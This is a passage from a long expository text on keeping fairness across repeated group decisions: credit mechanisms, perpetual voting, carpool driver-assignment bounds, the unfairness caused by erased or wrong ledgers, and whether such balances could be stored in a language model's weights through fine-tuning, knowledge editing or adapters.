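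The credit balance stands in for the whole history. Two people with eight credits have the same claim, however they came by them. Economists have a more explicit version of the idea, *promised utility*, in which the stored number is the average future benefit that a central planner has promised each person. Each decision has to satisfy

promise now = (1 − γ) × benefit from this decision + γ × next promise

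where γ is a number below 1 that expresses how much people value the future. If Cleo's promise is 0.5, a win is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, a loss raises her next promise to 0.56 and a win lowers it to 0.44. After six losses in a row the promise is 0.94. A seventh loss would raise it to 1.05, which is more than she would get from winning every future dinner, so the planner has to let her win. When the planner doesn't yet know what people will report, the equation has to hold on average.

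The planner chooses the winner and the next promises together, so that anyone who exaggerates today loses at least as much future benefit as they gain now. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2024) compares this planner with an ideal one who knows everyone's true benefit and always gives the resource to whoever would benefit most. Over T decisions, the average loss of benefit per decision is at most of order 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of decisions halves the bound. The loss shrinks faster when people often want the resource about equally, because the planner can then keep a promise to one person with little loss to another. The planner aims for the greatest total benefit, not an equal or proportional share for everyone.

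Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, ask what a credit system should guarantee to people who lend first and need help later. Suppose three departments each contribute one computer to a shared pool. Departments A and B want two computers in each of three rounds, and C wants none until the third round, when it wants six. A rule that ignores past rounds gives A and B 1.5 computers each in the first two rounds, then gives each department one in the third. A and B end with 4 each and C with 1, although each department asked for six in total.

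A mechanism is *credit fair* if some system of credits, starting from zero, satisfies five conditions:

- A person who uses less than they contributed cannot lose credits, and gains at most the difference. A person who uses more cannot gain credits, and loses at most the difference.
- If the others together use more than they contributed, the lender gains at least one credit for each extra unit.
- The total number of credits never grows.
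- A person with no debt gets at least what they contributed whenever they need it. A debtor's guaranteed minimum falls by the amount of the debt.
- Nobody receives more than their contribution plus their credits while someone else who wants more has less than theirs.

Zahedi and Freeman's mechanism, LendRecoup, satisfies all five. It meets demands up to each person's contribution plus credits, then shares out anything left, giving priority to those who have received least. In the example, C has two credits by round three and receives all three computers, so each department ends with a total of three.

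Any credit-fair mechanism that never wastes a wanted resource provably leaves everyone at least as well off as if they had kept their resources to themselves. Rules that simply favour whoever has received least do not guarantee this. In simulations with 50 users and demands taken from Google's records of a computer cluster, two such rules left about 36% of users slightly worse off than they would have been alone, while LendRecoup left none worse off.

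The ranking here also depended on the measure. The rule without memory came first on a score that compared the worst-off and best-off users relative to what each would have had alone. It came last when the comparison was relative to contributions, scoring 0.08 against 0.26 for LendRecoup.

To apply the result to the dinners, we would have to treat a friend's fair share like the contributed computer. This extends the result, because a restaurant booking cannot be split or lent the way a computer can.

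### Claiming losses that did not happen

If losses earn credit, people have a reason to fake them. Suppose all three friends like a new café that is certain to win, but Cleo says she dislikes it. Perpetual PAV then records one win each for Ana and Ben and none for Cleo. If the friends return to their usual disagreement the next week, Cleo gets pizza in weeks two, five and eight. If she had been honest, she would have got it in weeks four and seven.

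In *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) call this free-riding and prove that it can benefit the person who does it under every rule in two broad families except the one that always picks the most popular option, which is immune because it ignores the past. Free-riding can also backfire, because an early win gained by lying changes later decisions. In one of their examples, five people make five decisions under a rule that favors whoever has won least. If the first person falsely opposes the winning option in the second decision, she wins the third but loses two later ones she would otherwise have won, and ends with two wins instead of three.

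A person needs to know everyone's preferences on all the later decisions to find out in advance whether a lie will help. Even with that knowledge, the calculation is NP-complete for many rules that decide one issue at a time, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Lackner and colleagues don't regard this as complete protection, since modern software can solve many such problems in practice. They also simulated 1,000 series of 20 decisions by 20 people. Free-riding carried a substantial risk of leaving a person worse off, but it was more likely to help than to hurt.

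Credits have the same weakness. Zahedi and Freeman proved that no mechanism can at once be credit fair, avoid waste, treat people identically whatever their names, and always make honesty the best strategy. In their example, a person who needs one unit in the first round claims to need nothing. This earns a credit to use later, and the person receives 4.5 useful units over five rounds instead of 4. Under LendRecoup, nobody can gain within the current round by lying, so a person who lies to gain later has to give something up now and predict future demand correctly.

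A limited budget of credits offers a different kind of protection, since a person who claims that everything is urgent soon runs out. Banerjee and colleagues studied this for shared equipment such as telescopes, which researchers may need for several rounds at a time. Each researcher receives credits in proportion to their fair share, and the highest bid wins. A researcher's ideal benefit is the most they could get without competition while using the telescope for no more than their fair share of the time. Over many rounds, every researcher can secure about half of their ideal benefit, however the others bid.

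The half comes from a minimum price for longer reservations. Suppose the whole group has T credits for T rounds. At a minimum price of r credits per round, the others can block at most T/r rounds, which leaves a fraction 1 − 1/r of the rounds open. The researcher's own credits pay for only 1/r of their fair share of rounds. The smaller of these two fractions is largest when r is 2, where both equal one half. Banerjee and colleagues proved that no mechanism without money can guarantee everyone more than that. A simple rota can do much worse. If ten researchers each need the telescope on one random day in ten, a rota gives each of them only a tenth of their ideal benefit, because their turn usually falls on a day when they don't need it.

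People can also avoid having a win counted against them by staying away from the vote, and a ledger cannot easily distinguish this from an honest absence. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) found that absences lead to longer losing streaks and more unequal influence. They trained a separate AI delegate for each absent person to vote according to that person's preferences, and fairness usually returned to about the level of full turnout. Delegates might also remove the advantage of staying away on purpose, though a delegate trained on votes that misrepresented a person's preferences would repeat the misrepresentation.

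Hiding the balances, which implicit compensation does automatically, might discourage all this, but nobody appears to have tested whether hidden balances are harder to game. Lackner and colleagues' results give the idea some support, because a person who lacks information about others cannot be sure that lying will help. Cleo can still try her trick at the café without seeing any balance, as long as she knows that losses count in her favour later. The friends also remember where they have eaten, so anyone who knows the rule and the others' tastes can roughly work out the balances. Hiding them would stop Cleo from noticing that the assistant had failed to record one of her real losses. It would also rule out bidding with credits, since people need to know how many they have.

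## How much unfairness follows when the balances are lost?

The unfairness that follows from losing the balances is easiest to calculate for a simple chore. In the *carpool problem*, which Fagin and Williams posed in 1983, some members of a group travel together each day and one of them drives. Nobody knows who will turn up tomorrow. If d people travel, each owes 1/d of a ride, and a person's fair share is the sum of these fractions over the days they travelled.

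Naor (2004) proved in *On Fairness in the Carpool Problem* that only this definition meets four conditions: the shares add up to the number of days, people who travel on exactly the same days have equal shares, someone who never travels has a share of zero, and the share for two periods combined is the sum of the shares for each. A daily lottery among the people in the car would also give everyone this share on average.

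Driving is a burden, so here the group owes a debt to anyone who has driven more than their share. Most results are about cars with two people, where a simpler measure is enough. A person's *gap* is the number of times they have driven minus the number of times they have been the passenger. Someone who has driven 12 times out of 20 has a gap of 4 and has driven two more times than their fair share of 10. The gap is always twice the distance from the fair share, so the imbalance is half the largest gap.

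The *greedy rule* uses the balances to choose the driver, picking the person with the lower gap. If the same two people travel every day, they alternate, and the gap never exceeds 1. If they kept no record and tossed a coin each morning instead, the gap after 100 days would have a standard deviation of 10, with about a 6% chance of a 60–40 split or worse. *Online Carpooling using Expander Decompositions* (Gupta, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2020) also uses two people to show that the gap can grow with the square root of the number of rides when drivers are chosen at random.

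### Why the greedy rule works

Suppose we square everyone's gap and add up the squares. Two people with gaps a and b now travel together, where a is the lower or the two are equal. The first person drives, so the gaps become a + 1 and b − 1, and the sum of squares changes by

(a + 1)² + (b − 1)² − a² − b² = 2 − 2(b − a)

If the gaps were equal, the sum rises by 2. Otherwise it stays the same or falls, because gaps are whole numbers. A coin toss adds 2 on average whatever the gaps are, since it is as likely to widen the difference as to narrow it. After 100 coin tosses between two people, the sum averages 200, or 100 per person, which again gives a standard deviation of 10.

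With the greedy rule, the sum of the squared gaps is at most 2T after T rides, so nobody's gap can exceed √(2T). *Fairness in Scheduling* (Ajtai, Aspnes and colleagues, 1997) showed that the gap under this rule also has a limit that depends only on the number of people. The square-root limit stood until September 2026, when *The Cube-Root Phenomenon in Online Carpooling* (Bansal, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) proved that the largest gap is at most of order min(T^(1/3), n) for n people.

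Bansal and colleagues get a tighter limit because nobody can reach a large gap alone. The greedy rule raises a driver's gap from D − 1 to D only if the passenger's gap was also at least D − 1. Working backwards from a person with gap D, they found that at some earlier time about D/2 people must have had an average gap of at least about D/2. The squares of those gaps sum to at least order D³, and since the total can't exceed 2T, D is at most of order T^(1/3). With their constants, the limit is 4T^(1/3), which is 400 for a million rides, compared with about 1,400 from the simpler argument.

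No deterministic rule can do better than this order in the worst case. Suppose an opponent chooses the pairs for eleven people and always picks two with the same gap. Each ride adds 2 to the sum of the squared gaps, whoever drives. After 55 rides the sum is 110, the gaps are −5, −4 and so on up to 5, and no two people have the same gap. Under the greedy rule, no gap among eleven people ever exceeds 5. For n people the limit is (n − 1)/2, rounded up.

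### What the guarantees assume

The opponent who sees each decision before choosing the next pair is an *adaptive adversary*. An *oblivious adversary* may know the rule but has to choose all the pairs before the first ride. The distinction only matters for rules that involve chance, because anyone who knows a deterministic rule can work out its decisions in advance.

Randomisation helps a great deal against an oblivious adversary. *Online Carpooling Against an Oblivious Adversary* (Lei, November 2026) proved that a randomised rule can keep the largest gap to order (log T)^(1/3) with high probability, which matches the known lower bound. If two people's gaps differ by more than 27, the one with the lower gap has to drive. Otherwise the rule tosses a coin, weighted to keep large gaps very unlikely. The weights depend on all earlier requests to travel, so the record has to include those requests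 as well as the balances. Lei proved that suitable weights always exist, but left open whether a computer can find them quickly.

The constants are also large. Lei's limit on the gap is the larger of 300 and 40(c + ln 12T)^(1/3), and the gap reaches it with probability at most e^(−c). For any realistic number of rides, the limit is 300. The greedy rule already guarantees a gap of at most 50 in a group of 100 people, so Lei's result matters more for the theory than for a real carpool.

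Randomised rules also lose their advantage if people can choose their companions after seeing who drove. Fiat, Karlin and colleagues showed in *Carpooling in Social Networks* that no randomised rule can then guarantee a gap below about d/4, where d is the largest number of people that anyone travels with. In a real carpool, everyone sees who drove whether or not the ledger is public.

There is much less unfairness without an opponent choosing the pairs. According to Ajtai and colleagues, if every pair is equally likely each day, the greedy rule's expected imbalance on any given day is of order log log n, which rises by only about a third between a thousand people and a million. Even a perfect record doesn't remove all unfairness. *Online Discrepancy of Sparse Random Vectors over Long Horizons* (2026) shows that over T random rides, any rule will very probably allow a gap of order (log T /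 log n)^(1/3) at some point.

The record can be smaller than a balance for each person. Naor points out that each pair can take turns by remembering who drove last, which requires one bit per pair and no trusted bookkeeper. Nobody's gap can then exceed the number of people they travel with, and if one pair forgets, only those two people are affected. Taking turns sometimes works better than keeping full balances. Suppose 101 people live along a road and travel only with their next-door neighbours. A method by Fiat and colleagues, in which each pair alternates from a carefully chosen first driver, keeps every gap at 1 or less, while the greedy rule can let a gap reach 50 if ties are broken unfavourably.

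In a carpool, repaying a debt also requires an opportunity, because only the people in the car can drive. *The Optimality of the On-Line Greedy Algorithm in Carpool and Chairman Assignment* (Coppersmith, Nowicki and colleagues, 2005) compares this with a problem in which the rule can pick anyone in the group every time. In that problem, the best possible guarantee for the imbalance is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, and the greedy rule achieves it. For 1,000 people this is about 6.5, compared with 250 when they travel in pairs.

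### What it costs to erase the ledger

All these results assume that the record survives. The calculations of how much unfairness follows from erasing it are original to this text, but they use only arithmetic and the limits above.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a ride every day. The ledger resets to zero each Monday, and Ana always drives first that day, so she drives four times a week and Ben three. After 52 weeks she has driven 208 times and he has driven 156, a gap of 52. The ledger never shows a gap of more than 1, so an inspector who saw only the current week would find nothing wrong.

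If they tossed a coin each Monday to decide who drives first, the weekly errors would partly cancel. The gap would have a standard deviation of √52, or about 7. Over the same 364 rides, the possibilities are:

| Record | Who drives when the record shows a tie | Gap after 364 rides |
|---|---|---|
| Never erased | Ana | 0 |
| Erased weekly | Coin toss | Standard deviation 7 |
| None | Coin toss | Standard deviation 19 |
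| Erased weekly | Ana | 52 |
| None | Ana | 364 |

A ledger that is erased every week can therefore be worse than no ledger if the same person always goes first. The harm comes from the one ride still owed each Sunday. With six rides a week, every week would end level and no ride would be owed. The Reset memory that Alamdari and colleagues tested was safe for the same reason, because it returned to zero only when all the counts were equal. Ana and Ben could fix their problem by carrying over only who drove last.

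The same reasoning works for larger groups. Naor's condition that fair shares add up across periods means that a person's true gap is the sum of the gaps from each period between erasures. If K periods contain T/K rides each, the greedy rule limits the gap in each one to 4(T/K)^(1/3). In the worst case the same person is ahead every time, so the total is at most

K × 4(T/K)^(1/3) = 4K^(2/3)T^(1/3)

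The limit on unfairness is of order K^(2/3)T^(1/3), so dividing the record into K = 8 periods makes it four times as high. Periods of unequal length don't raise it further. If the group is small, K times (n − 1)/2, with the fraction rounded up, may be a smaller limit.

The worst case can happen because a deterministic rule that starts from an empty ledger makes the same decisions whenever the same requests arrive. If the eleven people repeat their 55 difficult rides every week and lose the record each weekend, the same person finishes five ahead every week. After 20 weeks that person's gap is 100, whereas an intact ledger would have kept it to 5.

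Breaking ties with a fair coin helps here too. If the requests are fixed in advance, each person's gap at the end of a period is then zero on average and independent of the gaps from other periods. The standard deviation of the total gap is at most 4K^(1/6)T^(1/3). If the group loses the record after every ride, K equals T, and this bound has the same order as the √T of plain coin tossing. The deterministic limit becomes of order T, because the same person could drive every time.

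### The three friends again

Ana, Ben and Cleo can lose even more from a reset. Under Lackner's Perpetual PAV, which gives less weight to people who have won more often, their weekly dinners go Thai, Thai, pizza, with a tie in the second week. If the assistant loses the counts every two weeks and ties go to Thai, it books Thai in both weeks and starts again, so it never reaches the pizza week. After a year Cleo has had no pizza, although her fair share is about 17 dinners.

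Changing how the assistant breaks ties doesn't restore her share:

| How often the counts reset | Ties | Pizza dinners in 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Every two weeks | Thai | 0 |
| Every two weeks | Coin toss | 13 on average |
| Every two weeks | Pizza | 26 |
| Every three weeks | Thai | 17 |

If ties go to pizza, the friends alternate, and Cleo gets about nine dinners that should have gone to the others. Resetting every three weeks does no harm, because everyone's balance returns to zero then anyway. Resetting every four weeks would again leave her short, with pizza at one dinner in four. So an operator can't judge the damage just from how often the assistant loses its record.

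### Wrong balances

A record can also be kept but contain a mistake. Suppose someone enters five drives by Ana that never took place. The greedy rule makes Ben drive the next five times. The ledger then shows them level, and they go back to alternating, but Ben has really driven five more times than Ana. The difference stays at about five for as long as they travel together, because the rule uses only the ledger, which doesn't show it. As a share of all rides, the difference shrinks from 5% after 100 rides to 0.05% after 10,000.

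The dinners behave the same way. If the ledger starts with one win that Cleo never had, her pizza dinners fall in weeks 5, 8 and 11 instead of weeks 3, 6 and 9. Every later pizza dinner is also two weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow. Erasing a ledger once is the same kind of error, equal in size to the balances outstanding at the time. To undo it, someone has to recalculate the balances from the original decisions.

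Recording errors can add up when they affect one person more than the other. If the program fails to record one in ten of Ana's drives, the greedy rule equalises the recorded drives, not the real ones. After 1,900 rides, Ana has driven 1,000 times and Ben 900, and the difference grows in proportion to the number of rides. If the program missed both people's drives equally often and at random, the errors would partly cancel, and the difference would grow only with the square root of the number of rides.

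Misreading a correct ledger is much less harmful. If a program picks the wrong driver whenever Ana and Ben are five or fewer drives apart, but reads larger differences correctly, they can never be more than six apart. Los and Sauerwald (2022), in *Balanced Allocations with the Choice of Noise*, proved a similar result for computer jobs. Each job goes to the less busy of two randomly chosen servers, except that an adversary may choose between them when their loads differ by at most g. However many jobs arrive, the load on the busiest of n servers is very probably within order g + log n of the average.

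Outdated readings do limited harm as well. Los and Sauerwald also studied servers that report their loads only after every n jobs. The excess load on the busiest server was of order log n / log log n, again regardless of how many jobs had arrived. Real requests aren't random, so applying this to people is an inference, but it suggests that a ledger updated every night is far safer than one emptied every night, because the updated ledger still contains the old debts.

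Alon, Gurel-Gurevich and Lubetzky (2009), in *Choice-memory tradeoff in allocations*, note that exact counts for 1,000 jobs on 1,000 servers fit in only 1,999 bits, or about 250 bytes. They also studied allocation rules with less memory, when each of n jobs can go to any of k random servers and k is at least of order log n. If k times the number of bits is well above n, a rule can keep every server's load below a constant. If that product is well below n, the rule does little better than placing jobs at random.

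That second result holds even for a rule with access to the entire history, as long as it can choose among only as many strategies as the small memory could distinguish. If the same is true of debts, a complete ledger helps little when the decision-maker receives only a very short summary of it. Alon and colleagues also considered rules whose whole plan is fixed in advance, regardless of where earlier jobs went. Even when such a rule has a very wide choice of servers for each job, the busiest server ends up about as loaded as under random placement. A model that has learned a fair-looking routine but doesn't track what happened would be in a similar position if the people it serves turned up at random.

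## Can a model's weights hold what is owed?

A balance can enter a model's weights only if somebody changes them on purpose. An operator could fine-tune the model on past decisions, reward it for compensating people, edit a single fact, or train a small add-on called an adapter.

Fine-tuning on past decisions relies on the model to work out the balances. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) showed that models can infer something similar. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were fine-tuned on the results of individual coin flips, with some coins landing heads 70% of the time and others 80%. It takes at least 122 flips to tell the two apart with 90% confidence, so no single example could reveal which coin it was. The models were not very accurate when asked for the probability, but those trained on the 80% coin leaned towards the right answer. That leaning was enough to identify the coin for 22 of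 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4. A balance requires more precision. If Cleo has had 32 pizza dinners out of 99 and should have had 33, the model has to detect a difference of one percentage point.

Rewarding compensation works through reinforcement learning. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes a reward that adds a moral judgement of each action to the ordinary payoff:

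R = R_payoff + α × R_moral

For the dinners, the payoff could be the number of friends who get the food they want, and the moral term could be 1 if the booking repays a debt and 0 otherwise. When Cleo is owed a dinner, booking Thai earns a reward of 2 and booking pizza earns 1 + α. With α at 0.5, the value in that study, pizza earns 1.5, so the assistant would still learn to book Thai. It would learn to book pizza only if α were above 1. This training teaches the model to repay debts but doesn't teach it the balances.

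*Knowledge editing* changes one fact in a model by calculating a small adjustment to particular weights. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) describes using a method called ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Apple" instead of "Microsoft". ROME changes weights in one of the layers that process the text. Someone could try to use the same method to make a model complete "The friend who is owed a dinner is" with "Cleo".

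An adapter adds a small correction to a model's weights and leaves the originals unchanged. LoRA, the most common kind, corrects a table of weights W by adding the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a typical adapter for it has about 131,000. An operator could keep an adapter for each group of friends and swap them as needed, but would have to train a new one whenever a balance changed.

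### Debts that have already been repaid

A balance written into the weights can be out of date after the next decision. After three Thai dinners, Cleo's balance is +1. Suppose the operator trains the assistant to treat Cleo as the person who is owed, and the assistant always favours that person. It correctly books pizza in week four, but its weights don't change, so it books pizza every week after that too. After a year of pizza, Ana and Ben are each about 34 dinners short.

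Regular retraining limits the imbalance. If the operator updates the weights every four weeks, the assistant books four pizza dinners, then eight Thai dinners, then repeats the cycle. Cleo gets her fair share over each twelve weeks, but the imbalance reaches 5/3, compared with 2/3 when the assistant uses Perpetual PAV and an up-to-date ledger. The operator also needs the correct balances before each retraining, so somebody still has to keep a ledger.

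The closest experiment to this problem is by Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained a small language model on sentences about where they lived. Between rounds of training, each person moved with a fixed probability. In the runs shown here, 30% of the training text was up to date and the previous round's model had written the rest. Some models continued from the previous round's weights, while others started again from the original ones. The table gives the share of people for whom the model named the current city, or one where they used to live:

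| Chance of moving between rounds | Continued weights: current city | Continued weights: former city | Original weights: current city | Original weights: former city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 28% | 21% | 12% | 8% |

Keeping the weights helped most when nothing changed. As people moved more often, models that kept their weights lost accuracy about four times as fast as those that started again, and they gave more outdated answers. A model trained only on current text was right about 53% of the time however often people moved, and at most 3% of its answers were outdated.

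A former city is like a debt that has already been repaid. Cleo's balance changes after every dinner, which is faster than anything Le tested. The model had 125 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

### Writing one balance after another

If the operator retrains after every dinner, the balances stay current, but the model has to absorb a long series of updates. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, on 20 invented facts, one at a time, then asked it about the first 19. When the training for each fact repeated one statement in two formats, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. On a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

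How well the model remembered an earlier fact depended most on how they trained the later ones. In a separate test, they trained the model on one fact and then on ten more. When the ten were repeated statements, the model answered less than 10% of questions about the first fact correctly, however it had learned that fact. When the ten used varied examples, it answered 44% to 48% correctly. By analogy, a model could lose Cleo's balance because someone later used repeated statements to train it on Ben's.

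The model also mixed up facts. When it had completely forgotten a fact taught by repetition, about 69% of its wrong answers contained details from a fact taught later. A similar mistake with balances could give Ben's dinner to Ana.

Separate adapters did not solve the problem. O'Neill and colleagues gave each fact its own adapter, kept all of them active, and discouraged them from overlapping. The model then answered 46.7% of the harder questions about earlier facts. It answered 44.4% when overlap was not discouraged and 45.6% when they merged each adapter into the weights. Loading only one group's adapter at a time might work better, because other groups' balances could not interfere.

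Repeated updates can also damage the model's other abilities. After the model was trained on 20 facts with varied examples, its score on a general 100-question test fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Tracking a weekly dinner would take 52 updates a year.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's old abilities than training on example answers, even when both teach the new task equally well. They could predict how much a model forgot from how far its behaviour on the new task had moved from where it started. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning, across several models and tasks, and examines the role of training on the model's own outputs.

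O'Neill and colleagues tried something similar for facts, training the model to imitate a copy of itself that had the new fact in its prompt. When the model practised on its own answers, it later answered 27% to 31% of questions about earlier facts correctly, compared with 13% when it practised on answers the copy had written in advance. Direct training on varied examples reached 46%. According to *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), methods for continual learning still involve trade-offs between learning new data, keeping old abilities, and using more data, computation or model components.

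### What later training does to an edit

A balance also has to survive unrelated training, such as when the operator fine-tunes the assistant to handle cancellations better. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) studied what such training does to edited facts across 254 configurations, which varied the model, set of facts, editing method, number of edits (up to 10,000) and fine-tuning method.

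They used three editing methods. MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers, AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that should not disturb existing knowledge, and MEND uses a small helper network to calculate the changes. They then fine-tuned the models on commonsense or multi-step questions, using LoRA, its variant DoRA, or full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

On a test that required the model to produce the edited answer, the average losses were:

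| Fine-tuning method | Share of editing success lost |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 38.10% |
| DoRA | 29.88% |
| LoRA | 28.71% |

These averages cover MEMIT and AlphaEdit on three models. The detailed results label LoRA and DoRA inconsistently, so the small difference between them means little. In one case, Cheng and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, and 93.23% of them worked. The success rate fell to 50.45% after fine-tuning with LoRA and to 24.36% after full fine-tuning.

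The overall success rate can stay the same even when fine-tuning breaks individual edits. Suppose 80 out of 100 edits work, and fine-tuning breaks eight of them but fixes eight that had failed. The success rate is still 80%. Cheng and colleagues therefore introduced the *edit flip ratio*, the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning, which is 10% in this example. The highest ratio they report for GPT-J is 25.27%, after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and fine-tuning with LoRA. This measure is more useful for debts, because Cleo gains nothing if her debt disappears and someone else's reappears.

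Some edits survived fine-tuning well. With 1,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-J, the success rate fell only from 99.10% to 98.74% after full fine-tuning. On GPT-2 XL it rose from 77.85% to 81.22%, because some edits that had failed began to work. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the edits had been interfering with one another and that fine-tuning removed some of this interference. Edits also tended to last when the new answer was a common word, such as "English" or "piano". If the same were true of people's names, a model would be more likely to lose a debt owed to someone with an unusual name.

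All the models in the main results are old and small: GPT-2 XL (2019, about 1.5 billion weights), GPT-J (2021, six billion) and Llama 2 (2023, seven billion). The newest model in the study, Llama 3.1 (2024, eight billion), gave results similar to Llama 2's. Cheng and colleagues expect the same of other models because the basic design is the same, but this remains a prediction. Size alone does not explain the differences between models, since GPT-J lost about 16% of its editing success on average and the slightly larger Llama 2 lost about 40%.

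Facts a model learned in its original training are more durable than facts edited into it later. Wen and Zhang compared 50 edited facts with 100 original ones in GPT-2 XL and ran a similar comparison with Llama 3 8B. They removed text related to these facts from the fine-tuning data, so that it would neither contradict nor reinforce them. Editing lowered the model's recall of the original facts from 100% to about 80%, where it stayed after fine-tuning on each of four tasks. Recall of the edited facts generally fell further, though edits made with a method called MALMEN lasted about as well as the original facts in three of the four tasks.

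An edit could be lost even when the model was confident in it. After the Windows Mobile edit, the model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%. After two passes through unrelated text, "Apple" was no longer among its top three answers. The original answer, "Microsoft", did not return, and "Intel" became the most likely answer. Wen and Zhang suggest that original facts last longer because the model was trained on them in many phrasings and stores them across many layers.

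Wen and Zhang also found that freezing layers can protect edits. When they edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL and fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th of 48, the edited facts lasted as well as the original ones. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite in Llama 2. With 1,000 edits, fine-tuning only the unedited layers reduced the success rate from 100% to 60.30%, while fine-tuning all the layers reduced it only to 90.55%. The results may differ because Wen and Zhang made one edit at a time in a single layer, while Cheng and colleagues made hundreds across several layers. Freezing the edited layers is therefore not a dependable way to protect a large set of balances.

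### How far the results apply to debts

No published study appears to have tested whether a record of debts survives in a model's weights. Experiments on how models retain facts suggest that unrelated training could erase a balance without any error message, and that the model might then name the wrong creditor just as fluently.

The loss rates from the editing studies do not apply to Cleo's balance. Many of the edits had to override a well-known, strongly learned fact with a false one. A model has no such knowledge of Cleo's dinners, which might make her balance easier to write into the weights. But her balance changes every week, so each new value has to override the earlier ones, and it never appears in the variety of texts that made the original facts durable. The studies also did not test whether a model can keep updating a number.

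Editing methods have improved. *Moir* (2026) reports that newer models, including Qwen 3, still answered 79.9% of the questions on a mathematics test correctly after 20,000 edits, compared with 10.9% for a standard approach. This removes the objection that frequent editing damages a model's other abilities, but it does not show that the edits would survive later fine-tuning.

### Looking for a balance in the weights

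An auditor could check Cleo's balance by asking the model, but the answer might be misleading, because a model that cannot answer questions about a fact may still retain much of it. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, the model could not answer any question about a fact it had learned through repetition in 54 cases. Training had made the model assign a higher probability to a sentence stating the fact, and in these cases 69% of that increase, measured on a logarithmic scale, typically remained.

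Replaced facts can leave traces too. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Holmov and others in which switching off less than 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of the edits tested. The researchers had chosen those weights using a different set of edits.

These techniques help detect whether a model has been tampered with, but when used to check debts, they could also recover ones that are out of date. An auditor who finds a trace of "Cleo is owed one dinner" cannot tell whether it is the current balance or one that the operator overwrote in the spring, because the weights don't record when a debt was learned.

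Finding the correct balance in the weights would not prove that the model uses it. *EtCon* (2025) describes edited models that have stored a new fact but fail to apply it in their answers. It adds a second stage of training, with reinforcement learning, to bring the answers into line with what the model has stored. An auditor would therefore have to test the bookings as well as the stored balance.

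Dispositions may be easier to detect. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment in which models fine-tuned to choose risky options could sometimes describe themselves as risk-taking. A model trained to compensate people might also be able to report that it does so, though not whom it owes.

### The case for learned compensation

A model can learn ways of treating people that nobody thought to write down. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which four players depend on a shared pool of resources. In each round, an allocator gives resources to the players, who decide how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40% before going back into the pool, which can hold at most 200 units.

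One rule gave each player a share in proportion to what they had just returned. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and were shut out permanently. Koster and colleagues instead trained a neural network to maximise the players' total earnings. It learned to withhold resources from such players for about one to five rounds and then bring them back with a generous offer. In games with real people, 65% of the network's games lasted to the final round, and all four players were still active in 55% of those. Under the proportional rule, 60% of games lasted that long, but none of them still had all four players active. Players also earned more in total under the network, and their earnings were more equal.

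The network's objective was to raise earnings, so it brought players back for that purpose, not to repay a debt. Its weights held a general way of treating people, while a separate memory of the current game held what had happened to these four players. The recurrent network that shared out doughnuts fairly well also had such a memory.

Koster and colleagues found the network's policy hard to explain, so they wrote a formula to imitate it. The formula splits part of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned. The fraction split equally is (R/200)²², where R is the amount in the pool, so it is about 0.32 when the pool is 95% full and almost zero when it is half full. In the next experiment, players earned about as much under the formula as under the network, with less inequality, and they judged the formula fairer and easier to understand. Players later earned more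 under a retrained network than under the formula, but with more inequality. The experiments support using training to discover a good rule, which people can then write down and apply to a ledger.

A ledger can miss some harms because it has no column for them. Suppose Ben gets the food he wants every week but has an hour's journey home each time. A ledger that counts only cuisines would show him doing well. A model that had learned to recognize when someone was getting a bad deal might choose somewhere closer after Ben complained, even if no one had defined distance as a loss. The model would still need Ben's complaint in its context, and the friends could add journey times to the ledger once they knew about the problem.

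Learned compensation could also avoid a central file of who got what. This is an advantage if the operator trains the model on invented people, because the weights then contain nothing about Cleo. If the operator trains it on the friends' actual bookings, the ledger may have the advantage, because the operator can delete a row from it, whereas traces of facts can remain in a model that no longer answers questions about them.

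A disposition to repay might last longer in a model's weights than a record of the balance owed. An operator can teach the disposition with thousands of varied examples, much as a model learns its original facts, and doesn't have to update it whenever the balance changes. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to act on moral preferences in economic games. When another player trusted it with money, it returned a large share. In a different game, it consistently offered to split a sum equally, but so did a version trained to act on self-interest, so equal offers alone are weak evidence of its morals. *MoralReason* (2025) notes that earlier moral training carried over to new games, but that these were too similar to the training games to show much about general behaviour.

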